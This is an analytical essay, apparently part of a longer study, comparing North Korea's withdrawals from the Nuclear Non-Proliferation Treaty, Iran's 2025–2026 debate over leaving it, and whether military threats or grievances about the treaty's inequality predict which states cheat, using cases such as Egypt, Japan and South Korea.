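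For the next decade North Korea claimed a "unique status", neither fully in the treaty nor out of it. It let inspectors service their cameras and seals but not carry out full inspections. In spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor's used fuel despite the IAEA's attempts to stop the unloading. The fuel held evidence of how the reactor had been operated, and North Korea said the fuel could still be measured later. On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended technical co-operation, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA, though it did not revive its withdrawal from the NPT.

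The Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 ended that crisis. North Korea froze its reactors and its reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them in stages. The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. It also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards normal relations.

The hardest question was when full inspections would resume. Kang Sok Ju, the chief North Korean negotiator, said that the army thought the reactor project "was a trick to reveal military sites". He offered full co-operation with the IAEA once 70 to 80 percent of the reactor components had arrived. The final text scheduled full inspections for after "a significant portion" of the project was complete but before the key nuclear parts were delivered. North Korea was thus willing to admit an agency it called an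 American tool, provided that it received most of the reactor components first.

Both sides then fell short of their commitments. According to KCNA, the reactor contract came almost eight months late, ground was not broken until August 1997, and Washington did not substantially ease sanctions until September 1999. KCNA left out North Korea's own conduct. Farago reports that by the late 1990s North Korea was secretly pursuing nuclear weapons again, this time by enriching uranium, and that around 2000 it received a "starter kit" from Pakistan.

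In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang about the enrichment. The United States said the officials had admitted to a nuclear programme. In a statement of 12 December, recorded by the Acronym Institute, North Korea accused Washington of misleading the public with that claim. The United States had by then stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea ended the freeze in the same statement. North Korea expelled the inspectors, the IAEA's Board passed a second critical resolution on 6 January 2003, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty on 10 January.

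### The two statements

In two statements on leaving the treaty, North Korea (officially the DPRK) complained of threats, biased inspection, the treaty's two-tier structure and promises that it accused the United States of breaking. The IAEA report of 1993 reprints the first statement in full. The second is the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003).

| Kind of complaint | March 1993 | January 2003 |
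|---|---|---|
| Threat | Team Spirit as a "nuclear war rehearsal"; American nuclear weapons supposedly still in South Korea; a plan to "stifle" North Korean socialism | The "axis of evil" speech; North Korea as a target of pre-emptive nuclear attack; talk of "blockade" and "military punishment" |
| Biased inspection | Use of American intelligence; demand to see military sites; no inspection of American bases in South Korea; leniency towards Japan and South Korea | Two IAEA resolutions that Washington "instigated"; silence about American violations |
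| Two-tier structure | American neglect of duties "as a nuclear-weapon state"; a closing appeal to the interests of developing countries | None |
| Broken American promises | The withdrawal of American weapons as "trickery" | End of the oil supply; abandonment of the 1993 promise and the Agreed Framework |

Both texts focus mainly on threats. Each opens with danger to the nation's sovereignty and security, and in each North Korea ties a change of course to an end to American nuclear threats. Kang gave the same account in March 1993, when the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted him as saying that North Korea had joined the treaty to get nuclear weapons out of the South. In 1993 the government also demanded that the IAEA become impartial again. Ten years later it dropped that demand and offered to prove its good faith through a separate check by the United States, without the IAEA.

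Article X gives any state leaving the treaty a reason to write about threats. But the events the state cites must also relate to the treaty's subject, and thirty years of unfinished nuclear disarmament would have met that requirement more easily than a military exercise. North Korea could have strengthened its case, and pleased many non-nuclear-weapon states, by accusing the five nuclear-weapon states of breaking Article VI, but it did not mention that article in either statement.

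North Korea's complaint about American bases was the closest it came to objecting that the treaty was unfair. The IAEA wanted to inspect North Korean military sites but would not inspect American ones in South Korea, in large part because of the treaty's unequal inspection rules. This gave North Korea a real grievance about the treaty's two-tier structure. Yet it was objecting to the weapons of the United States, which it had fought from 1950 to 1953, and to the supposed nuclear ambitions of two nearby American allies, South Korea and Japan. It did not complain about Britain, France, Israel or India, whose weapons posed little danger to it.

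Some of the threats were real, though North Korea exaggerated them. Its charge about pre-emptive nuclear attack seems to merge two American documents, which the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* treats separately. A September 2002 report emphasised pre-emptive attacks on countries developing weapons of mass destruction and named North Korea. A leaked nuclear policy review listed North Korea as a country against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons, but did not mention striking first with them, a difference that would not have reassured North Korea's military much.

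The broken promises of 2003 count as a fairness grievance in the broad sense, because a nuclear-weapon state had failed to do what it said it would. North Korea had a fair complaint about the delays, but its case about who wrecked the agreement was poor. However, it said it had lost electricity and protection from attack, and a more equal NPT would not have provided either.

### What a charge of bias can show

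North Korea's complaint about the inspectors was partly true. The IAEA acknowledged using information from a third party, and according to Pak it showed satellite photographs to its Board on 22 February 1993. The United States was North Korea's main enemy, and the Korean War had ended in an armistice. A government in that position might well fear that inspectors' findings would reach American military planners, even if it had no plutonium to hide. Pak also says that at Board meetings in December 1991 and February 1992, developing countries had opposed the use of such intelligence, so the objection did not come only from a state under suspicion.

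But the complaint does not explain the discrepancy, which came from material North Korea itself had presented to the inspectors. American intelligence helped them decide where to look next. The IAEA said it had no interest in anything at the sites that was military but not nuclear, and in March 1993 Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would limit the security risk without weakening the inspection. North Korea replied that special inspections "could not be a matter of discussion".

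North Korea would have had reason to call the inspectors biased whether or not it was hiding plutonium, so the accusation alone doesn't show which was true. To show selective enforcement, it needed to point to a state with a similar discrepancy that the IAEA had let pass. It named Japan and South Korea but described no such discrepancy in either. South Korea's safeguards lapses came before the IAEA in 2004, after North Korea had made both statements. The agency was certainly stricter than it had been a few years before, but that was because Iraq had deceived it.

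North Korea's resentment may have been sincere. Its officials could have hidden plutonium and still believed that the inspectors were working for the enemy. But North Korea complained only after the inspectors had found evidence of hidden plutonium, and the complaint does not explain why it had hidden any.

### Fear, bargaining or politics at home

Farago attributes North Korea's behaviour to insecurity after it lost its protectors. The Soviet Union established diplomatic relations with South Korea in September 1990, and China followed in 1992. Both wanted to trade with the richer South, and the North's economy was failing. Kim Jong Il, then the heir apparent, had already written in the mid-1980s that a country could not depend on others for its defence.

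Moscow's change of sides explains why North Korea would not give up its nuclear work in 1993 better than it explains why the work began. The reprocessing plant was nearly complete in 1992 and had handled fuel in 1990, so the decision to build it must have come before Moscow changed sides. Farago traces the programme's origins to American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the later deployment of nuclear weapons in the South, which fits the dates better. He also counts the need for economic help as a security motive, because collapse would have ended the Kim regime. That stretches the term too far, because nuclear weapons do not deter a famine, even though a famine can bring down a government.

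Another view is that the nuclear programme was mainly a bargaining chip. Kraglund sees it as leverage for starting negotiations and winning rewards, although he also blames the 2003 withdrawal on the approaching war in Iraq and the Bush administration's policy. The timing of both withdrawals supports the bargaining view. North Korea halted the first the day before it would have become final. The Independent reported that during the second, two North Korean envoys were meeting Bill Richardson, an American politician who had negotiated with the North before. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) reported that North Korea had offered to reconsider its withdrawal if oil deliveries resumed.

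The main problem with this explanation is that North Korea hid both its plutonium and its uranium enrichment, while a government that wants payment for giving up a programme has to let the other side know it exists. North Korea was also enriching uranium, or preparing to, while it was still receiving oil under the Agreed Framework. That looks more like keeping a weapon in reserve in case the deal failed. The enrichment project began before George W. Bush took office in January 2001, so his "axis of evil" speech a year later cannot have caused it, though the speech may have helped persuade North Korea that little of the deal was left to save.

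The third explanation concerns politics within the ruling group. A CIA estimate that Farago quotes suggested that Kim Jong Il was refusing full inspections partly to reassure hardliners and his father's old guard. They associated the younger Kim with a failing economy and fruitless approaches to the West, and there were rumours of opposition in the army. A show of defiance could help an heir in that position. But the estimate was an outside guess about one of the world's most closed governments. Kang's account of the generals is not independent support, because he found it useful to tell the Americans how difficult they were. Kim also later approved the Agreed Framework over the army's apparent objections, which suggests that he depended on the army less than the estimate implied. The argument is even weaker for 2003, when he had led the country for more than eight years.

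What North Korea asked for in talks changed less than its circumstances did.

| Occasion | What North Korea asked for |
|---|---|
| Before signing safeguards, to 1992 | Withdrawal of American nuclear weapons; a binding security guarantee; simultaneous inspections |
| Agreed Framework talks, 1994 | Security guarantees; two reactors; relief from sanctions; normal relations |
| Withdrawal, January 2003 | A non-aggression treaty with the United States; a resumption of the oil supply |

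Every list of North Korea's demands included a promise not to attack. Fear is hard to separate from bargaining here, because safety from the United States was one of the things North Korea was bargaining for. It also wanted to deal with Washington on an "equal footing", as KCNA put it, which was a wish for status through recognition by one great power rather than equality among the treaty's members. On this evidence, regime survival was probably the most constant motive, and aid was a second aim that grew as the economy shrank. After the invasion of Iraq, a ruling-party commentary said that North Korea had acted to avoid "the miserable fate of Iraq". The commentary appeared eleven weeks after the withdrawal, so it is weak evidence of the original reason, but it fits the earlier demands.

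### Did North Korea legally leave?

North Korea said in 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it argued that only one day of the three months' notice remained because the rest had run in 1993. This argument depends on whether North Korea paused or cancelled its notice on 11 June 1993. If it paused the notice, the count could resume where it stopped. If it cancelled the notice, it had to give a new one and could not have left before 10 April 2003. Article X makes no provision for pausing a notice.

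The purpose of the notice period weakens North Korea's case. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the three months were meant to give the UN Security Council time to deal with a departure that might threaten peace. Letting a state use up almost all of that period and then suspend its notice for ten years defeats that purpose. North Korea had also told the other members, in the aide-mémoire that Pak circulated, that the suspension was a "policy commitment" to the United States. But the treaty requires notice to every member, and nothing in it lets two governments decide another member's right to that notice.

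North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing are also open to objection. In 1993 it cited the Team Spirit military exercise and the request for special inspections, according to the British minister Douglas Hogg's summary to Parliament in Hansard's *North Korea*. The request was an odd ground for leaving, since North Korea had agreed to the procedure for special inspections only a year earlier. If a request to check a suspicious declaration counts as an extraordinary event under Article X, any state that inspectors catch has a right to leave. But the article leaves that judgment to the withdrawing state and names nobody to overrule it, so a weak reason does not clearly make a withdrawal void.

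NTI says the "generally held view" is that North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003. But according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, neither the depositaries (the governments that keep the treaty's official records) nor the other parties had issued a statement saying so. When 10 April arrived, China and Russia blocked an American-led attempt to agree on a Security Council statement, the Acronym Institute reports.

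Members have practical reasons to leave open whether North Korea still belongs to the treaty. If they declared that it had left, they would be accepting that a state can break the rules, refuse inspection and then leave with its plutonium. They would also be conceding that the IAEA had lost its right to inspect under the safeguards agreement, which lasts only as long as membership. If they declared that North Korea was still a member, they would have to treat its six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 as violations of Article II by a state they had no means of bringing back into compliance. Leaving the question open allows governments to urge North Korea to return without first agreeing on whether it ever left. They have also failed to agree on proposals to make withdrawal harder for the next state.

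## What drives Iran's debate about leaving the treaty?

Iranians who want to leave the NPT argue mainly that membership did not protect their country from attack. Some also object to the treaty's two-tier structure, but most of their public statements mention it briefly or not at all. Iran was still a member on 24 November 2026, when foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Because the outcome is still open, nobody can yet infer a motive from it.

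### From the 2015 deal to the withdrawal bills

In May 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and brought back its sanctions. Iran later exceeded the deal's enrichment limits. According to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. On 16 June, while the bombing continued, Baghaei said that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. The Greek site Dnews (2025) also quotes the spokesman for parliament's security commission, who wrote that the treaty was supposed to guarantee Iran's security but had become a cause of insecurity.

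Iran did not leave the treaty. In July 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending inspectors' access until Iran's nuclear sites were secure. European governments then moved to restore the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. On 26 September, as the Security Council was voting on the sanctions, Pezeshkian told reporters in New York that Iran had no intention of leaving the treaty, according to LB.ua's *Iran's President Says the Country Will Not Leave the Nuclear Deal* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. The sanctions returned the next evening.

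On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the leader, elected his son Mojtaba, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. On 28 March an MP, Malek Shariati, introduced the "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation" bill. According to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026), the bill aims to leave the treaty, repeal the law that put the 2015 deal into effect, and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. Parliament had not met in person since the war began, and the Guardian Council, which can veto laws, would also have had to review the bill. Meanwhile, Iranian diplomats submitted five working papers for the treaty's review conference, which opened on 27 April.

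Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in mid-June to start work on a peace agreement, but about three weeks later they were exchanging strikes again, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council. Four days later a group of MPs demanded withdrawal from the treaty, and on 20 September Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal* (2026) reported that MPs had submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board. Libnanews says they could not debate it until the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, agreed. The Paydari Front, a hardline faction, called for withdrawal on 24 October, and on 12 November the Assembly of Experts asked the authorities to study the idea.

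### The reasons in seven public texts

The grouping of MPs gave four reasons in its statement of 13 September, which Mehr News printed in full. It said that international bodies had not protected Iran's nuclear sites, that enemies had attacked the sites and killed scientists, that Iran had received none of the benefits that Article IV promises, and that the IAEA used inspections as cover for spying. Mehr News also published statements by the Islamic Society of Managers, a conservative association, and by a group of former officials.

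Four texts from October and November can be compared. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) summarises the Paydari Front's statement. Hamzeh made the case in *From Quranic Rules to Political Realism*, published in the hardline newspaper Kayhan. Kayhan also printed a letter from 52 student associations, and the Iranian news site Tabnak printed the Assembly of Experts' statement.

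| Text (2026) | Attack and deterrence | The IAEA and similar bodies | Benefits of membership | Unequal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping of MPs, 13 September | Two wars, killings of scientists, threats of nuclear attack | Spying; failure to protect sites; the referral | Denied, despite Article IV | "Structural discrimination", in passing |
| Islamic Society of Managers, September | Bombing and killings | Spying; silence about the attacks; biased reports | None for Iran | "One-sided" inspection, in passing |
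| Former officials, late September | Bombing and killings; need to rebuild deterrence | Spying; silence about the attacks; biased reports | Rights denied, in passing | "One-sided" inspection, in passing |
| Paydari Front, 24 October | Recent wars prove that Iran needs nuclear weapons | Not in Khatiri's summary | Not in Khatiri's summary | Objection to a system of haves and have-nots |
| Hamzeh, early November | Attacks on Iranian soil | Spying; help for the attackers | Promised at first, in passing | Some states build bombs freely while others face strict controls; Israel's exemption |
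| Assembly of Experts, 12 November | Enemy threats; need for deterrence | No hope in international institutions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Student associations, mid-November | Attacks despite inspections and limits | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All seven texts cite the danger from Iran's enemies. The MPs describe the NPT as an exchange in which members give up nuclear weapons for guarantees of their rights and security. The treaty contains no promise to defend members or their reactors, and Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak had already shown that inspections do not prevent an attack. But the complaint doesn't depend on a legal promise, because two nuclear-armed states bombed a country that had given up the right to nuclear weapons, and its membership did not prevent the attack.

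The accusations against the IAEA vary in quality. The former officials complain that its head, Rafael Grossi, would not condemn the attacks, and that he gave the attackers a pretext by alleging concealment while acknowledging that he had no information about a weapons programme. Hamzeh goes much further and accuses him of giving Iran's enemies the coordinates of its nuclear sites. The evidence given for the gravest charges is little more than leaked documents, including Israeli files that Hamzeh says Iran's intelligence ministry obtained. The MPs also say that Iran had fully kept its obligations, but its earlier secret work contradicts this.

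Even if the spying charge is false, Iranians who believe it have a security reason to end inspections, because they think inspectors help attackers find targets. North Korea made a similar accusation in 1993, but nobody had recently bombed its reactors. According to Minval Politika's *Iran Says It Is No Longer a Member of the NPT*, Iranian MP Abolfazl Zohrevand complained that Grossi had passed documents to Israel, which has never joined the treaty. He evidently feared Israel and resented its freedom from the treaty's rules, but his remark does not show which mattered more to him.

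The complaint about missing benefits is closer to a pure fairness grievance. Ebrahim Rezaei, the parliamentary commission's spokesman, said in March that the treaty "has had no benefit for us". A senior official, Ali Larijani, said much the same about three months after the June 2025 war, according to Kayhan's *Why Has a Change in Nuclear Doctrine Become a Public Demand?*. Sanctions have cut Iran off from much of the trade that Article IV encourages. But the MPs exaggerated when they claimed that Iran had been completely deprived, since Russia remains involved in the Bushehr nuclear power plant. As in Iran's earlier claims to enrichment, the comparison was with other non-nuclear-weapon states, not the five nuclear-weapon states.

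The American exit from the nuclear deal in 2018 gave Iran strong grounds to complain of a broken promise, yet the texts of autumn 2026 focus on bombing. Article X may partly explain this, since it requires "extraordinary events" for withdrawal, which gives MPs who want a lawful exit a reason to talk about attacks. The grouping of MPs quoted the article at length. The Assembly of Experts did not cite it in its passage on the treaty, but the clerics still wrote only about threats, deterrence and the failure of international institutions. Al-Manar, the television channel of Lebanon's Hezbollah, added in its own report that Israel had never signed the NPT, a comparison the clerics had not made in that passage.

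### The Paydari Front and the two-tier structure

The Paydari Front comes closest to citing the treaty's inequality as a reason to leave. According to Khatiri, it objected to the division between nuclear haves and have-nots and said that recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons for deterrence. He does not quote the statement, so it is unclear how much weight the front gave each argument, and he was writing for the Middle East Forum, a hawkish American think tank. UA.News' *Iranian conservatives call for withdrawal from NPT*, which summarises a report by Al Jazeera, confirms that the front asked parliament and the Supreme National Security Council to begin withdrawal. It mentions no complaint about inequality and describes the demand as a call to build nuclear weapons as soon as possible.

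If Khatiri's summary is right, the front used both arguments to support the same conclusion. A government that only wanted equality could ask the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm or demand that Israel accept inspections. The front reportedly wanted a deterrent, which would address the threat of attack but leave the treaty as unequal as before for everyone else. Its members may sincerely resent the rules, but the inequality is more than fifty years old, and the front reportedly based its case for nuclear weapons on wars fought in the previous 17 months.

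Hamzeh makes the clearest complaint about status in his article. He says the treaty promised disarmament and peaceful technology, but in practice some states make bombs while others live under strict control. He adds that Israel accumulates weapons and no institution dares to question it. He also cites religious principles. One forbids Muslims to let unbelievers dominate them, another forbids harmful commitments, and a verse of the Quran allows Muslims to renounce an agreement if they fear treachery. The last two concern danger, while the first concerns dignity. The first comes from a verse that the former officials also used to open their statement, and it expresses a wish to be free of enemies' control rather than to have the same rank as Britain or France.

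### What the calls follow

Calls to leave have tended to follow attacks and new pressure. Iranian officials announced a withdrawal bill within days of the first strikes in June 2025, and Shariati introduced his bill a month into the 2026 war. In August 2026, Ebrahim Rezaei called withdrawal the "best response" to growing American economic pressure. The September campaign began within days of the IAEA referral. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes the growing calls to attacks on nuclear sites, continued threats and lost confidence in safeguards.

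None of these calls followed a broken disarmament pledge or a new exemption for another state. Shariati introduced his bill in response to the war, a month before the opening of the April and May 2026 review conference, which was an obvious occasion to protest about the two-tier structure. The September evidence fits the fairness explanation better, because the MPs called the referral groundless, which is a charge of unfair enforcement. But Iran had barred inspectors, so the Board had an obvious reason to act. A group of MPs also issued a nearly identical statement, printed in Kayhan, that did not mention the referral. The referral evidently strengthened the case for leaving, but supporters could make that case without it.

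Iran's debate about deterrence began before the June 2025 strikes. About a year earlier, Kamal Kharrazi, an Iranian official, told Al Jazeera that Iran would have to change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. MPs raised a change in defence doctrine in autumn 2024. The strikes then brought about the condition Kharrazi had described. Changing doctrine is different from leaving the NPT, because Iran could build a weapon secretly while still a member, or leave without building one.

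It is harder to tell when the calls die down, because newspapers report threats more readily than silence. Senior officials have tended to play down withdrawal when they were trying to keep diplomacy open. Pezeshkian did so at the UN in September 2025. On 31 October 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said it was unclear whether Iran would remain a member if war broke out again. The next day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that Iran was a member and upheld its commitments. (Mohsen Rezaei is the former Revolutionary Guard commander who asked Khomeini for atomic weapons in 1988.)

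Fear does not explain every rise in calls to leave the treaty. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in mid-November, just after the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely. If immediate danger alone drove the calls, they should have eased. Iranians may have doubted that the improvement would last, and the American naval blockade continued. Some may also have thought it safer to leave at a calmer moment.

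Domestic politics is another explanation. The Paydari Front opposes talks with the United States, which President Pezeshkian generally supports. UA.News reports that supporters of the hardline bloc had held nightly rallies for 200 days, and that the political group backing one Paydari-linked MP proposed to impeach Araghchi after he attended the UN General Assembly. A demand to leave the NPT makes Pezeshkian's diplomacy harder and forces his allies to defend an unpopular treaty. Proto Thema, citing the Telegraph, reports that the front's leader, the former nuclear negotiator Saeed Jalili, had argued for years that Iran should resist American pressure rather than seek a compromise. The wars gave this existing faction a much stronger argument, as Sagan's domestic politics model would predict.

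Peace would test these explanations better than another war. If the United States ended the war and the blockade, and Iran's leaders believed it would not attack again, calls to leave should fade if security drives them, even though Israel kept its bomb. If a fairness grievance drives them, they should continue and focus on other states' privileges. If factional rivalry drives them, they should rise and fall with the Paydari Front's quarrel with the president.

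### Why Iran has stayed

Iran can threaten to leave the NPT only while it remains a member, and Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that the threat was more useful to Tehran than an actual exit. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, thought it was meant to win concessions from Washington and especially from European governments. Mohsen Rezaei came close to confirming this in September, when he said that withdrawal depended on how Washington behaved and listed Iran's terms for ending the war, according to Report's *Iran says US, Israeli actions could justify withdrawal from NPT* (2026). Those terms were an end to the fighting on all fronts, the release of seized assets and the lifting of the blockade, none of which would make the NPT more equal.

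Kayhan's article on nuclear doctrine says openly that publicising the demand helps persuade enemies that Iran is serious and not weakened. When a reporter asked Baghaei in October whether his ministry would use the bill as leverage against the IAEA, he replied that the debate was very serious and that Iran was a member "for now" (Sputnik Iran, 2026). The threat has not achieved much so far. Iranian officials raised it in June and July 2025, but the UN sanctions returned that September, the United States and Israel attacked the following February, and the IAEA's Board made its referral in September 2026. With the UN sanctions already back, European governments have less to threaten Iran with and less reason to bargain over its membership.

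Leaving the treaty would carry an immediate military risk. Bayat said that other governments would almost certainly take withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted to build nuclear weapons or keep that option open. Israel and the United States would have the three months' notice period to decide whether to attack. Iran has no earlier notice it could use to shorten that period, as North Korea had in 2003.

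Membership without inspections also leaves Iran's enemies unsure what it can do. Since the strikes of June 2025, inspectors have been unable to verify where much of the 60-percent uranium is. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, told DW that leaving would turn a dispute about compliance into an explicit statement of intent. Some Iranians who want a tougher nuclear policy agree, and Kayhan describes one camp that prefers to keep the ambiguity. Zohrevand told TASS that the attacks had already pushed Iran out of the treaty and that it did not need to announce anything. But uncertainty did not protect Iran from attack in February 2026. It may even have encouraged the attack, since an enemy that does not know where the material is may assume the worst.

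Russia gives Iran a further reason to stay. Bayat said that withdrawal could complicate civilian nuclear co-operation, including Russia's work at Bushehr, although lawyers would have to examine existing agreements separately. Melnikova (2026) reports in *Do Not Expect Iran to Leave the NPT Soon* that neither Russia nor China supports leaving. Both tried to delay the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, but only Algeria and Pakistan joined them on the 15-member Security Council. The sanctions returned anyway, but Iran has few other powerful supporters. Pezeshkian denied at the time that other countries could decide whether Iran stayed, though he may still have had to consider their views.

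Iran's MPs cannot withdraw the country from the treaty on their own. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's security commission, said in November that withdrawal bills were already registered and that parliament would act quickly once the leadership decided, according to Kommersant's *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Leave the NPT*. Manouchehr Mottaki, an MP and former foreign minister, claimed that all 290 members would sign if Mojtaba Khamenei agreed. These statements commit the MPs to very little because they leave the decision to the leadership. Tabnak's *The Experts' Message on Defence Doctrine* similarly points out that the Assembly of Experts asked the authorities only to examine withdrawal. The request still matters because the Assembly had chosen the new leader, and because the idea had until then circulated mainly in parliament.

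### The Iranian case against leaving

Iranian opponents of withdrawal argue that leaving would make the country less safe, but they rarely defend the treaty as fair. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security commission, warned that withdrawal could suggest a move towards nuclear weapons and help other governments act against Iran. Ali Jannati, a former minister, said that even talking about withdrawal was wrong and would "impose another war on the country". Khatiri quotes both men and also cites a more hesitant view from Khabar Online, a news site close to the security establishment. The site expects significant harm from withdrawal but allows that the gains might justify it.

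The former officials who want to leave accept that Iran would face political pressure and probably new sanctions. They argue that these problems would be manageable and smaller than those of the present course, which has led to "bombing, assassination and humiliation". This is their best argument, because staying in the treaty has not kept Iran safe, but leaving might not either. Iran would face the greatest danger after giving notice and before it had a usable weapon, when its enemies would have a reason and time to attack. The former officials propose consulting other governments first, especially China and Russia, but neither of these supports withdrawal.

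## Do threats or grievances predict which states cheat?

Military threats predict which states seek nuclear weapons better than grievances about the NPT do, but they still predict this poorly, because most threatened states never try. The best-known statistical studies measure wars, rivalries and alliances but not resentment, so the evidence on grievances comes from comparing a few countries. Those comparisons suggest that resentment more often leads a government to reject or criticise the treaty than to join it and cheat.

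### What four violators leave out

Finding out whether threats or grievances predict cheating requires comparing violators with members that complied. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all had enemies and all complained at some point about unequal rules, but researchers study them because they cheated. If nine in ten violators have a dangerous enemy, having one predicts cheating well when only one in ten compliant members has one, but not at all when nine in ten do. The same applies to grievances.

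A longer list of violators adds a little evidence. Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, counts 16 states, besides the five nuclear-weapon states, that had an active weapons programme at some time since 1968. Nine were NPT members for at least part of that time: the four familiar cases plus South Korea, Taiwan, Romania, Yugoslavia and Syria. The treaty had 187 members by 2010, so about one in twenty had sought a bomb while belonging to it. South Korea feared North Korea, Taiwan feared China and Syria had fought Israel, but this list also includes only violators, so it can't show whether threatened states are more likely to cheat.

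Selective enforcement may also bias the evidence. *Enforcement* (2022), a chapter in Kaplow's later book *Signing Away the Bomb*, points out that states always have discretion over whether to punish a violation, so some violators face sanctions while others escape. A government that Washington regards as an enemy has more to fear from the United States and probably also gets more attention from American intelligence, so scrutiny alone could produce a link between threat and known cheating. Counting American partners such as South Korea and Taiwan reduces this bias, but nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret.

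States also chose whether to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes several kinds of member. Some never wanted a bomb and joined gladly. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspectors then hindered them. In a few, new rulers came to regret their predecessors' promise. All of them have reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb, so membership alone does not show which kind a state is. Libya, which sought a weapon both before and after it joined, does not fit any of these descriptions well.

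India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty, so a study confined to members omits some of the most threatened states and, in India, one of the most aggrieved. Similarly, in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li examined all 109 states eligible to join a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons and found that those involved in military conflict were less likely to ratify. Kaplow (2015) devised a "nonproliferation score" to estimate each state's underlying policy preferences, which treaty membership alone may not reveal.

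### Sorting states by threat and grievance

A fairer test is to sort states by threat and grievance before looking at what they did. In the table below, high threat means a government had recently fought, or had good reason to expect to fight, a strong or nuclear-armed enemy. Strong grievance means it persistently complained in its diplomacy that the treaty was unfair. Both ratings are judgements, and some states moved between cells.

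| | Strong grievance | Weak grievance |
|---|---|---|
| **High threat** | India: refused to join; tested in 1974 and 1998. Iran: cheated, though its loudest complaints came after its exposure. Egypt until 1979: considered a bomb but built none | Japan: studied a bomb but built none. South Korea and Taiwan: had programmes in the 1970s and gave them up. Iraq, North Korea, and Libya after 1986: cheated |
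| **Low threat** | Egypt since 1979: no known weapons programme. Brazil and Argentina: refused to join until the 1990s; scholars dispute whether they sought a bomb | Libya before 1986: cheated, largely for prestige. Canada, New Zealand and many others: complied |

Some threatened states sought a bomb and others did not, both among those with a strong grievance and among those without one. The low-threat, strong-grievance cell is the most useful for judging the fairness explanation, because fear can explain little there. It contains no member known to have cheated. Because the cases were hand-picked, the number of states in each cell cannot show how often grievances contribute to cheating, though a single case can show that a grievance is not enough to make a state cheat.

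Egypt is the best single case against the fairness explanation. It fought four wars with Israel between 1948 and 1973. It signed the NPT in 1968 but delayed ratifying while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Egypt ratified in 1981, two years after making peace, although Israel had neither joined nor disarmed. The grievance remained, but the danger of war had shrunk. Egyptian diplomats have protested against Israel's exemption ever since, and nobody has found an Egyptian weapons programme, although Egypt failed to report some nuclear experiments.

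Egypt was also held back by its weak nuclear industry and by the large amounts of American aid it received after the peace, which it would have risked by building a bomb. An equally resentful state with better scientists and less to lose might have behaved differently. Even so, Egypt has complained for more than forty years without a known weapons programme, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that resentment of selective enforcement is enough to make a member cheat.

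Japan had the scientists and the money that Egypt lacked. Kaplow describes how China's first nuclear test in 1964 and the negotiations over the NPT led Japan to set up several secret commissions, which studied a possible bomb into the early 1970s. Japanese officials warned American representatives that more tests by India or others, or a Chinese build-up, could prompt Japan to seek its own deterrent. Defence officials argued in a 1974 memo that if Japan developed the ability to make a bomb, the United States would probably offer it firmer nuclear protection to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Japan decided to rely on US nuclear protection and ratified the NPT in 1976.

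These officials were worried about other countries' weapons and about American reliability, as the security explanation predicts. But Japan also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Public opposition was strong after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When the government reviewed the question again in 1994 and 1995, it concluded that a bomb would not serve its strategic goals and cited possible harm to the non-proliferation regime as one of the drawbacks.

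South Korea shows what can happen when an ally's protection looks doubtful. The United States withdrew about 20,000 of its troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons programme soon afterwards. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the programme was still under way. In 1976, under heavy American pressure, it cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. American protection probably explains why Park began better than why he stopped, since Washington also threatened to cut off co-operation that South Korea badly needed. The treaty was just as unequal when he gave way as when he began, so its unfairness does not account for the timing, and neither does South Korea's grievance over Japan's freedom to enrich and reprocess.

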